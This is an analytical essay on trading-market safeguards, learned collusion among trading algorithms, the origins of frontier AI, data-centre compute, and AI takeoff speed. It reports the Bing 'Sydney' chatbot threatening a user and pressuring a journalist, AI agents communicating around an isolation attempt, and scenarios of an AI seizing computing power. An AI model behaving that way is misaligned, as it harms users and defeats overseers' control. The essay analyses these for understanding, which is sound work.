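| Control | Who operates it | What triggers it | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading pause | The exchange | A price moves too far, too fast | Related markets, unless they pause too |
| Price band | The exchanges | An order would trade too far from recent prices | Sharp moves inside the band |
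| Pre-trade limit | The broker | An order looks mistaken or would breach a credit or capital limit | Harm from many firms that each stay within their limits |
| Kill function | The trading firm or the exchange | Someone decides to use it, or a preset rule does | Trades already completed |

In May 2010 the SEC was already working with exchanges on pauses for individual stocks. Since 2013 the exchanges have used price bands, which for large companies are usually set 5 per cent above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. If trading is stuck at the edge of a band for 15 seconds, the stock pauses for five minutes. CME Group (2010) had urged regulators to apply the same limits to shares and the contracts based on them, so that a fall in one market could not continue in the other. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes the company's current safeguard, which can pause a whole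 group of related futures and their options when one leading contract moves too fast.

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to block mistaken orders, and orders that would exceed preset limits, before they reach an exchange. The rule was in force when Knight failed. Knight's compliance department had checked the firm's compliance mainly by listing existing controls and confirming that they worked, and had concluded that the firm satisfied the rule. It had not considered what would happen if the order-sending system went wrong. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

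Since January 2018, European Union rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel all their waiting orders on every exchange. Firms must also know which algorithm and which trader is responsible for each order. A kill function would have let Knight's staff stop the trading without finding the faulty server, provided they also kept the system from sending new orders.

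The evidence that pauses help is mixed. E-mini futures started to recover after their pause while many shares without one kept falling, but that is only one case, and CME Group, which ran the pause, had an interest in presenting it as a success. Pauses worked less well on 24 August 2015, when US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. This made it harder to work out what a fund was worth when some of the shares it held weren't trading. China dropped a new market-wide halt in January 2016 after four days, because investors had rushed to sell before it could lock them in. A pause works best when the problem is a brief shortage of buyers and when traders don't fear being unable to sell.

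The evidence for pre-trade limits is stronger because it is easier to see what they block. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority found that the bank's hard limit blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to a selling algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. Pop-up warnings stopped none of the order, as the trader could dismiss them without reading them all.

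### Programs that learn not to compete

The trading programs of 2010 mostly followed rules that people had written. Newer ones can learn by trial and error, and they may learn behavior their owners never asked for. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), using a simulated market in which several programs receive some information about an asset's future value. Each program tries trades of different sizes and keeps a running estimate of how profitable each size is.

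If all the programs buy heavily, the price rises at once and the profit disappears. Each earns more when they all hold back, but any one of them could gain in the short run by buying a little extra. The programs learned to hold back anyway, even though they could not send messages to one another and nobody had told them to cooperate.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways that trading programs can end up colluding, which they call artificial intelligence and artificial stupidity. The first can occur when there is little random trading. A program can then treat an unusual price as a sign that a rival has bought too much, and it responds by trading aggressively for a while. The threat of this response deters the others from buying too much. The second can occur when there is so much random trading that the programs can't interpret prices this way. It results from a flaw in how they learn. Heavy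 trading sometimes loses money by bad luck, and a program that has had such a loss avoids heavy trading from then on, so it never discovers that heavy trading is usually profitable. A lucky gain doesn't cause a similar lasting error, because the program repeats the trade and corrects its estimate. Over time all the programs become too cautious, and they all profit from it.

This is a simulation, and the programs need a very large number of rounds in a stable market to learn the behaviour. Real markets change, and a new competitor could undercut the group. The closest field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that where two stations competed, margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted pricing algorithms. Such behaviour is awkward for regulators because competition law usually depends on finding an agreement, and here there may be none.

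In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the same concern, warning that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and then act to make it more likely, without their managers intending or noticing it. The committee presented this as a possibility, not something it had observed. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, reported that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring how financial firms use AI and lacked much of the data they need.

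### From trading programs to advanced AI

Most AI agents act over seconds or hours, so the Knight failure is a better guide than the millisecond jumps to how much time their overseers will have. Knight's staff had 45 minutes but couldn't use that time, because they had to understand the fault before they felt able to act on it. An automatic limit doesn't need a diagnosis, whether it applies to a trading program or to an agent that spends money or deletes files.

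But someone has to choose what the limit measures. Exchanges can watch a price, and brokers can add up exposure. Overseers of an agent can count its payments, messages or password uses, but they have no similar running total for deception or bad advice. Limits would also need to cover groups of agents, as the pauses for related futures do, since each agent may stay within its own limit.

Markets also have safeguards that the open internet lacks. Every order passes through an exchange, which can refuse it and can identify the account that sent it. Exchanges can also reverse many mistakes, as they did when they canceled thousands of trades after the flash crash, whereas a leaked medical record can't be made private again.

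The biggest difference between these trading programs and AI agents may be their aims. The fund's selling program did not represent Stop Logic and could not work around it, and Power Peg could not have hidden its orders from Knight's staff. The OpenAI agents that found a way to communicate in July 2026, despite the company's attempt to isolate them, could treat a restriction as an obstacle. A safeguard that works on a trading program because the program cannot model it needs to be tested against systems with that ability.

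## Where did the most capable AI systems in fact come from?

The most capable AI systems of December 2026 are large models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, not trading programs. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are some months behind. It is debatable whether any of these models already matches skilled people across most intellectual tasks, but they are close enough to serve as a test of the four claims.

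| Claim | Result by December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware: large server farms | Right | Developers train all the leading models in data centres, and run the strongest ones there too |
| Owner: firms that already run large networked services | Half right | Google is among the leaders and a trading firm produced DeepSeek, but OpenAI and Anthropic began as laboratories with no such service |
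| Product: the search engine or trading system itself | Mostly wrong | General ability came from training models to predict text, and companies connected them to search afterwards |
| Unplanned origin | Wrong about the systems, partly right about their abilities | The developers were trying to build general AI and said so |

### The data centres

The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and other evidence. It measures computing power in H100 equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips, a type of AI processor introduced in 2022, that would provide the same power. In late November 2026 the five largest sites by electrical power were:

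| Site | Power for computing | H100 equivalents | Owner of the chips | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Prometheus | 676 MW | 770,000 | Meta | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 769,000 | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |

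The 99 data centers that Epoch AI tracks have a combined power capacity of 20.4 gigawatts including cooling, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. San Diego, for comparison, uses about 0.8 gigawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. About four in five of Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to the same source.

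Colossus 2 can perform roughly 3 × 10²¹ operations a second. That is about 150,000 times the speed of the IBM supercomputer that Legg described in 2009, though the comparison overstates Colossus 2's advantage because its operations use much less precise numbers. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study of more than 500 machines, had put the doubling time at nine months.

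Google is missing from the table because it spreads its chips over many smaller sites. It trained Gemini 2.5 across several neighbouring buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*

Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that New Carlisle alone has cost about $39 billion. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a total of $720–740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter. For all of 2024, *Big Tech hyperscalers will spend 700 billion on AI infrastructure this year* (Goldman, 2026) gives a total of just over $200 billion, while Fitzgerald's figures imply about $250 billion. Some of this money goes to things other than computing, such as Amazon's warehouses. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses a narrower measure, US investment in computing infrastructure,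 and puts it at 1.4 per cent of GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share.

No robot, home computer or basement project has produced a rival to these systems. The 2010 commenter who thought a small group might manage with a $5–20 million cluster was close to the reported cost of one final training run. DeepSeek reported that this run, for its V3 model in 2024, would have cost about $5.6 million in rented computing time. But it used 2,048 data-centre processors, and the figure leaves out all earlier research and failed experiments.

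### How long does a hardware lead last?

Tyler estimated that server farms were five to ten years ahead of everyone else. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming processor costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

The researchers first worked out how large a model would fit on the processor, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has about 30 gibibytes of usable memory. A model with 40 billion parameters takes up about 20 of these if each parameter is compressed to roughly half a byte, and the text in progress and other overheads take up almost 9 more. The researchers then compared the best models small enough to fit with the best of any size. The smaller models lagged by an average of about seven months on a test of PhD-level science questions and twelve months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. For example,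 LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74 per cent on the science test in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 per cent the previous December.

Epoch AI warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular tests.

Larger open-weight models are closer to the frontier. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which no closed model had been clearly better. When it required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. Both figures may be too low, since open models tend to do worse on tests that developers can't see in advance, and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

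Government testers have got similar results. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute put the same model four to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity.

These lags can't be compared directly with Tyler's estimate. He estimated how long it would take other people to get equally powerful computers, whereas Epoch AI asked how long it took them to get equally capable models. Better algorithms can produce such models without equally powerful computers.

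Models with similar abilities can take very different amounts of computing power to train. Epoch AI's data give an estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot released in January 2026, scored about the same on Epoch AI's overall index but took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, or 86 times fewer. If computing power doubles every 18 months, an 86-fold difference amounts to a hardware lead of almost ten years, the top of Tyler's range. Moonshot caught up in less than seven months. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but even if it were ten times too high, the hardware lead would be more than four years.

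Better algorithms probably account for only part of this. Developers of later models can also read published research, buy or generate better training data, and train on the answers of stronger models, a technique called distillation. Some of a small model's ability can therefore come from a large model that somebody else trained in a data centre.

A gaming processor is also far too slow to train a leading model. A top one can do roughly 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and at that rate training Kimi K2.5 would take about 900 years. Kimi K2.5 is also much too large to run on one gaming processor. A person at home can use a recent model, but can't train one from scratch or run thousands of copies at once.

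The hardware claim was right about where the leading systems would come from, but Tyler's figure was a poor predictor of how long their owners would stay ahead. A company with an enormous lead in computing power may have only a few months before others can download a model of similar ability.

### Who built the leading models?

Google is the strongest evidence for Tyler's view, which ranked search companies first. In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer. This type of neural network calculates how much each word in a passage matters to the meaning of the others. It can process all the words of a training text at once, so it makes good use of large numbers of chips. Nearly every leading language model since has been a transformer or a close relative. Google also bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its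 other main AI research group in 2023. The combined group builds Gemini.

DeepSeek supports Tyler's second choice, trading firms. Liang Wenfeng, who co-founded the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, set up DeepSeek in 2023 with the fund's money. High-Flyer had already bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, investors were so surprised by how much it had achieved with limited hardware that Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

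Meta and xAI are tied to social networks, which Tyler didn't list but which are also large networked services. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, the year after he bought Twitter, and later merged the two companies. The combined company is now part of SpaceX, which is why the name SpaceXAI appears in the table of data centres.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't fit the prediction, because neither ran a search engine, a trading desk or a large server farm when it started. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Microsoft invested $1 billion in it in 2019 and built it a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics processors. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Google and Amazon later became major investors in the company and supplied it with computing power.

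They also don't own the chips at any of the five largest sites. Epoch AI suggests that they have relied on bigger partners partly because electricity companies hesitate to build expensive connections for a young firm that might go bankrupt. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all the computing power at an older site from SpaceX, a competitor, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*.

Z.ai is another exception. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), its GLM models go back to a research group at Tsinghua University. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released.

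Tyler was right that money and large computers would matter a lot. According to Epoch AI (2026), Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Oracle own more Nvidia computing power than anyone else, and all of them already ran large computing businesses. But he was wrong to expect that the firms with the computers would also do the decisive research. The sceptical commenter in the 2010 thread, who thought funding and good colleagues mattered more than servers, was closer to right about OpenAI and Anthropic. Both assembled a research team first, and investors then gave them access to the machines.

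Owning a successful search engine may even have slowed Google down. Google had a capable conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021, but did not offer the public a chatbot based on it until March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, told employees in December 2022 that the company had to be more cautious than a small start-up because people trust Google's answers.

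Governments have not publicly produced a leading model, as Tyler expected. A secret project could still exist, though a data centre as large as Colossus 2 would be hard to hide from the satellites that Epoch AI relies on.

### Did search or trading produce the general ability?

"Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer and tested it mainly on translating English into German and French. OpenAI then trained transformers to predict the next word in large collections of text, which gave them broad knowledge and many of their skills. Developers now train the models further on people's ratings of their answers and on problems with checkable solutions, such as those in mathematics and programming. None of these stages rewards a model for ranking web pages or making profitable trades.

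The fund High-Flyer contributed money, chips and engineers to DeepSeek. DeepSeek trained its models on text and code, and it didn't turn the fund's trading software into a chatbot either. DeepSeek's history therefore supports the claim about owners but not the claim about products.

Search did help in less direct ways. Google's search business paid for much of its research, and voice search led the company to design specialised AI chips. In 2013 Google's engineers calculated that if people spoke their searches for three minutes a day, the company would need about twice as much computing capacity. They designed a more efficient chip instead, and Google now trains Gemini on that chip's successors. By the same reasoning, though, video games were also a driving problem for AI, because Nvidia originally developed its graphics processors for them.

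Search companies' private data turned out to be less important than some people had expected. Most of the training text for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 came from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies web pages and gives the copies away, so OpenAI did not need Google's search records.

In 2019, Google improved its search engine by using BERT, a transformer language model trained to fill in missing words, to interpret queries. Here too, the model learned about language by prediction before it became part of the search engine.

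#### Bing becomes a chatbot

Of all search engines, Microsoft's Bing came closest to turning into a conversational AI. On 7 February 2023 Microsoft announced a new version with a chatbot. The software turned a user's question into search queries, passed the results to a model from OpenAI and displayed the model's answer with links to the sources. Microsoft later confirmed that the model was an early version of GPT-4.

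The chatbot soon behaved in ways that Microsoft had not intended. When a user asked for showtimes for a new film, it said that the year was still 2022, then demanded an apology after the user disagreed. It threatened a student, Marvin von Hagen, who had published its hidden instructions, which gave it the internal code name Sydney. It told Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*, that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife during a two-hour conversation.

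Microsoft wrote on 15 February that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that it sometimes copied users' tone. A language model produces each reply by continuing the conversation so far. As a conversation becomes longer and stranger, it looks less like a normal exchange with a search assistant, and a strange reply becomes more likely.

Two days later, Microsoft limited users to 5 questions per session and 50 a day. After the fifth question, users had to start a new session, which removed the earlier conversation from the model's input. The company said that only about 1 per cent of conversations contained 50 or more messages. It raised the limits to 6 and 60 within days, then increased them further. In early March it let users choose between more creative and more precise answers.

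The limits made long conversations impossible without changing what the model would do in one. They were quick to apply because the chatbot ran on Microsoft's servers, so the company could change it for everyone at once. An earlier warning came in November 2022, when a user complained on a company forum that Sydney, a chatbot Microsoft was testing in a few countries, was rude.

People who opened Bing found something that could write poems, argue and discuss its own feelings. These abilities came from a model that OpenAI had trained separately and Microsoft had added to the search engine, not from years of improving Bing's rankings. The case therefore supports the product claim less than it first appears to.

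#### Kelly's forecast for 2024

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, predicted in the magazine in 2014 that by 2024 Google's main product would be AI instead of search. He thought Google was using search to improve its AI, because every query and every click on a result helped to train it. Most people assumed that Google was using AI to improve search.

Measured by revenue, the forecast was wrong. In 2024 search brought in about $198 billion of Alphabet's $350 billion. Search revenue was still growing in the third quarter of 2026, when it reached $63.4 billion, 12 per cent more than a year earlier (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). That was roughly half of Alphabet's total revenue, which was then running at about half a trillion dollars a year. Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and AI models, had more than doubled its revenue in a year but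 was still smaller than search.

Kelly was more accurate about how the product would change. In May 2024 Google began showing AI-written summaries above many search results in the United States, so a search now often produces an answer from Gemini as well as a list of links. It is fair to call that an AI product, though advertising still pays for it. Kelly's explanation of how this would happen was less accurate, because language models learned mostly from what people had written and much less from what they had clicked on.

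Investors now worry that AI will damage the search business. Growth in Alphabet's search revenue slowed from 19 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 to 12 per cent in the third, and the company's shares fell almost 13 per cent the day after it announced the results. The product claim was based on the assumption that a company would build AI by improving its search engine, and left out the possibility that AI might give people a reason to stop using search engines.

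### What remains of the unplanned origin?

The organisations behind the leading models announced their ambitions long before they built those models. DeepMind's founders set out in 2010 to "solve intelligence". OpenAI's 2018 charter committed it to working towards artificial general intelligence, defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Liang told an interviewer in 2023 that DeepSeek had the same goal, and Meta named its AI division Superintelligence Labs in 2025.

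The commenter Manfred was therefore right to expect somebody to build general intelligence on purpose before anyone could do it by mistake. hairyfigment had asked whether people would first use the same knowledge to make money. They did, by selling access to models that were only partly general, but by then the developers had declared that they aimed to build general intelligence.

A weaker version of the claim still holds, because models acquire abilities and habits that nobody specified. Microsoft didn't design its Sydney chatbot to tell a journalist that it loved him. The transformer also came out of work on translation. Its inventors hoped to apply it to images, sound and video, but their paper doesn't mention general intelligence. So a crucial part of today's systems came from people working on a narrower problem, even though the companies that assembled the systems knew what they were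 trying to build.

Some of the companies paying for the hardware also describe their aims in more ordinary terms. Fitzgerald counts how often each company mentions superintelligence when it reports its financial results, and in October 2026 Amazon and Google did not mention it. Amazon instead told investors that its cloud business could reach a trillion dollars in annual revenue within five to ten years.

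## Would an AI that starts on large servers improve suddenly or gradually?

A company that has just trained a model in a data centre has enough hardware to run a great many copies of it. Some people expect an advanced machine intelligence in this position to far exceed human ability within months or even weeks, which is called a fast takeoff. Others expect years of improvement with no obvious turning point. Starting on large servers removes several obstacles to a fast takeoff, but also one of the ways a sudden jump could happen.

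### From one program to a data centre

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a series of blog posts in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about takeoff speed in late 2008. "Foom" was their word for a very fast takeoff. They debated whether a single AI, or a small team of AIs, could improve itself until it outclassed everyone else. Such a program might begin on modest hardware. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, it takes over all the poorly defended computing power on the internet and then keeps rival AIs out.

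Hanson doubted that such a small group could get so far ahead. He imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and emerges only when it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better computer tools. Six years later, Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Yet these tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

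Yudkowsky thought the difference lay in how quickly a competitor can use its output to make its next improvement. A computer mouse helps an engineer edit a document but doesn't make the engineer think faster. An AI that improves its own algorithms also gets better at improving them.

An AI in a data centre would start with much of what the program on one machine had to acquire. Its owner has already installed the chips and connected the power. Engineers can copy a trained model onto more processors in minutes, whereas raising and educating a human researcher takes more than twenty years. AI research consists largely of writing code, running it and studying the results, all of which can happen in the same data centre. The system can also use its network connection to read papers, download software and rent more machines.

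An AI can't gain suddenly from hardware it already uses. A program that escaped from one home computer onto a million others would have a million times as much computing power. An AI that already ran in the largest data centre of 2026 would gain a factor of perhaps 10 or 20 by seizing all the others that Epoch AI tracks. In an undated talk, *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?*, Tyler made a similar point about existing networks and old experimental data. He noted that people were already using networks of computers to factor large numbers and send spam, and that researchers were re-analysing each other's data. He expected them to do much more of both before superintelligence arrived, which would leave less for it to exploit.

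### How many copies could it run?

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of text. Two of these go into predicting the token (a multiplication and an addition), and about four go into working out how to adjust the parameter. Generating a token takes only the first two. So a cluster that trains a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens in *T* seconds performs 6*ND*/*T* operations a second. If it is equally efficient at generating text, it can produce:

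tokens per second = (6*ND* ÷ *T*) ÷ 2*N* = 3*D* ÷ *T*

The number of parameters cancels out. With 15 trillion tokens and 100 days (8.64 million seconds) of training, the cluster can generate about 5.2 million tokens a second. If each AI worker produces 10 tokens a second, about three times as fast as people talk, the cluster can run about 520,000 workers at once, including on nights and weekends.

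In practice the number would be much lower. To produce a token, chips must read the model's parameters from memory, and this can take longer than the arithmetic. Operators reduce the problem by producing tokens for many workers at once, but generation usually still uses the chips less efficiently than training does.

Long tasks also require more computation per token, because a standard transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones. A model with 80 layers, each 10,000 numbers wide, has about 100 billion parameters. For each new token, every earlier token adds roughly 4 × 80 × 10,000 = 3.2 million operations. With 62,500 earlier tokens, the comparisons take 2 × 10¹¹ operations per new token, as much as the rest of the calculation. Engineers can reduce this extra computation but not eliminate it.

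Model size matters too, despite cancelling out of the formula. If a company spends the same training budget on a model four times larger, it can afford only a quarter as many training tokens, so *D* and the number of workers both fall to a quarter. With illustrative values for all three effects, the estimate shrinks quickly:

| Assumption added | Workers at 10 tokens a second |
|---|---|
| Generation is as efficient as training | 520,000 |
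| Generation is a quarter as efficient | 130,000 |
| Long contexts double the work per token | 65,000 |
| The model is four times larger, with the same training budget | 16,000 |

Even 16,000 AI workers would make a very large research department. But each is a stream of text, and its value depends on how good the model is. Copies of one model tend to share its blind spots, so the last thousand may add little. They also occupy chips that the company could use for experiments or paying customers.

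### The company as the seed

Tyler expects the thing that improves itself to start out as a company, including its staff, computers and existing software, rather than as a program. He asked when the takeoff should be considered to have begun if Google produced the first machine intelligence to take off. He dated the company to 1996 and counted 15 years of self-improvement with little sign of advanced AI. The end of the takeoff is equally unclear, because machines overtake people in one field at a time. They were better at factoring large numbers long before they could hold a conversation.

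In *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, Tyler wrote that networks of people and machines design today's machines, with the machines doing a growing share of the work. He expected no sudden change when the last people left the process, because software would already be writing most of the code.

That doesn't follow. By Amdahl's law, which Gwern used against tool AI, people who account for 10 per cent of the time in each research cycle limit the speed-up to tenfold, however fast the machines are. If their share falls to 1 per cent, the limit rises to a hundredfold. Removing the last human steps could therefore speed up research more than removing all the earlier ones. Tyler's better reason for expecting a gradual takeoff was that people would want to review the code and would deliberately stay involved.

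J. Storrs Hall, another sceptic about fast takeoff, expected the first human-level machines to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. He thought the first AI computer scientist would add just one more scientist to the field. Tyler replied that an adult researcher who could be cloned might have a much greater effect than one person. Hall had the order wrong, since programming was among the first skilled jobs that models did well. The copy calculation supports Tyler's reply.

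Hall made a stronger argument about hardware, that a machine good at software would do better to buy its chips from Intel than to learn to make them. Tyler agreed that it would start by trading. Whoever makes the chips, a new factory takes years to build, and a large data centre and its power supply can take more than a year. Some knowledge also requires slow tests in the physical world. A model can play a million games of go in a simulation, but testing whether a drug is safe over five years takes at least five years, unless somebody discovers a reliable substitute for the trial.

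Close competition makes it less likely that one company will get far ahead of the rest. Hanson listed several conditions that keep competitors level, including leaks of information, shared standards and firms' need for inputs from each other. All three apply to AI companies. Anthropic, for instance, gets computing power from its competitors Google and SpaceX, so they share in its gains. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, and the top two companies are even closer together. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 162.5 points in data from 1 September 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was less than a point behind. However, the index covers released models, and a company might have a longer lead with the models it uses internally.

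### Returns on reinvestment

A lead of a few months would matter much more if each improvement greatly accelerated the next. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called this the question of returns on cognitive reinvestment. A system uses its computing power and intelligence to develop better hardware or algorithms, which make it more intelligent, and then repeats the process.

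Yudkowsky explained the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A reaction's growth depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. The growth was this slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons were delayed, arriving only when the products of fission broke down. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had given a *k* of 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

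| Returns | Yudkowsky's name | The argument for it | What would happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* below 1 | Fizzle | Most problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal gain | Millions of brilliant machines would achieve only slightly more than one |
| *k* slightly above 1 | Combustion | The world economy is full of intelligent agents who reinvest, and it grows at a steady exponential rate | Growth would speed up gradually, leaving people some chance to react |
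| *k* well above 1, without delays | Explosion | Human ancestors became much more intelligent without exponentially more evolution | One AI could improve itself far faster than the economy around it |

When an AI runs in a data centre, the company can use better software the same day, while new chips take longer to arrive. Better software is therefore like the prompt neutrons in a nuclear chain reaction, and new chips are like the delayed neutrons. Yudkowsky's intelligence explosion requires high returns from rewriting software, or from buying or stealing time on existing servers, before anyone has built another chip factory.

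He warned against taking the comparison too far. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate when the reaction would sustain itself, but nobody understands thinking that well. An AI might also try to get round an obstacle, whereas uranium does nothing to push the control rods back out.

### Can software improve without more chips?

Researchers have since tried to estimate the returns to software alone. They use a measure called *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency therefore requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). If AI does all the research, and software twice as efficient does twice as much research each month, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

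Each doubling takes 11 per cent less time than the last if *r* is 1.2, and 19 per cent more if *r* is 0.8. With a first doubling of six months and *r* fixed at 1.2, an infinite number of doublings would fit into 55 months. That is impossible, so *r* would have to fall or progress would have to hit a physical limit.

Estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI put it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a median of 1.2 for AI in 2025, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They thought that fully automating AI research would probably compress more than three years of progress into one, but gave only about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten.

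Experiments are a further difficulty, because they need computing power as well as ideas. Economists often describe this kind of dependence with a formula in which *L* is research labour, *C* is computing power for experiments, and both start at 1:

speed of progress = (½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other. If *L* grows without limit and *C* stays at 1, progress speeds up by a factor of at most 2^(−1/ρ). This limit is 32 if ρ is −0.2, about 6 if it is −0.4, and 2 if it is −1. A company could not exceed it even by adding half a million AI workers.

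In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour replaces computing power, using data on four leading AI companies. In one version of their analysis, labour replaces it easily, so a shortage of computing power would not limit progress. In another version, which assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, labour can hardly replace it at all. Davidson argued the same year that a shortage of computing power would probably matter only late in a software explosion. Researchers can learn from small experiments and choose better ones, and more efficient algorithms let them run more experiments on the same chips. Small experiments can mislead, though, since some methods work only at large scale and others stop working there.

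### METR's time horizons

METR measures AI progress with a time horizon. It pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the professionals' time to the model's chance of success. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in professionals' time, at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success.

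Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of tenfold growth a year. METR (2026) had earlier found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, or just over threefold growth a year. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

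A 27-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long a model works unattended, and models usually finish several times faster. The people timed were new to the project, so an employee who knew the code would need less time. The tasks also have clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring, unlike most jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that models do worse on messier tasks, and that a thousand separate one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks.

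The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. METR's previous task set had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) added the uncertainty in human times to the analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

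Multiplying a task's length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may explain some of the fast early growth in time horizons, though the best models passed 30 minutes some time ago.

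Judgement is a bigger problem for predicting takeoff from these figures. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction depends on this kind of judgement, which is harder to train because nobody can check the answer quickly.

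### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR staff also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, where they held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, training compute and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

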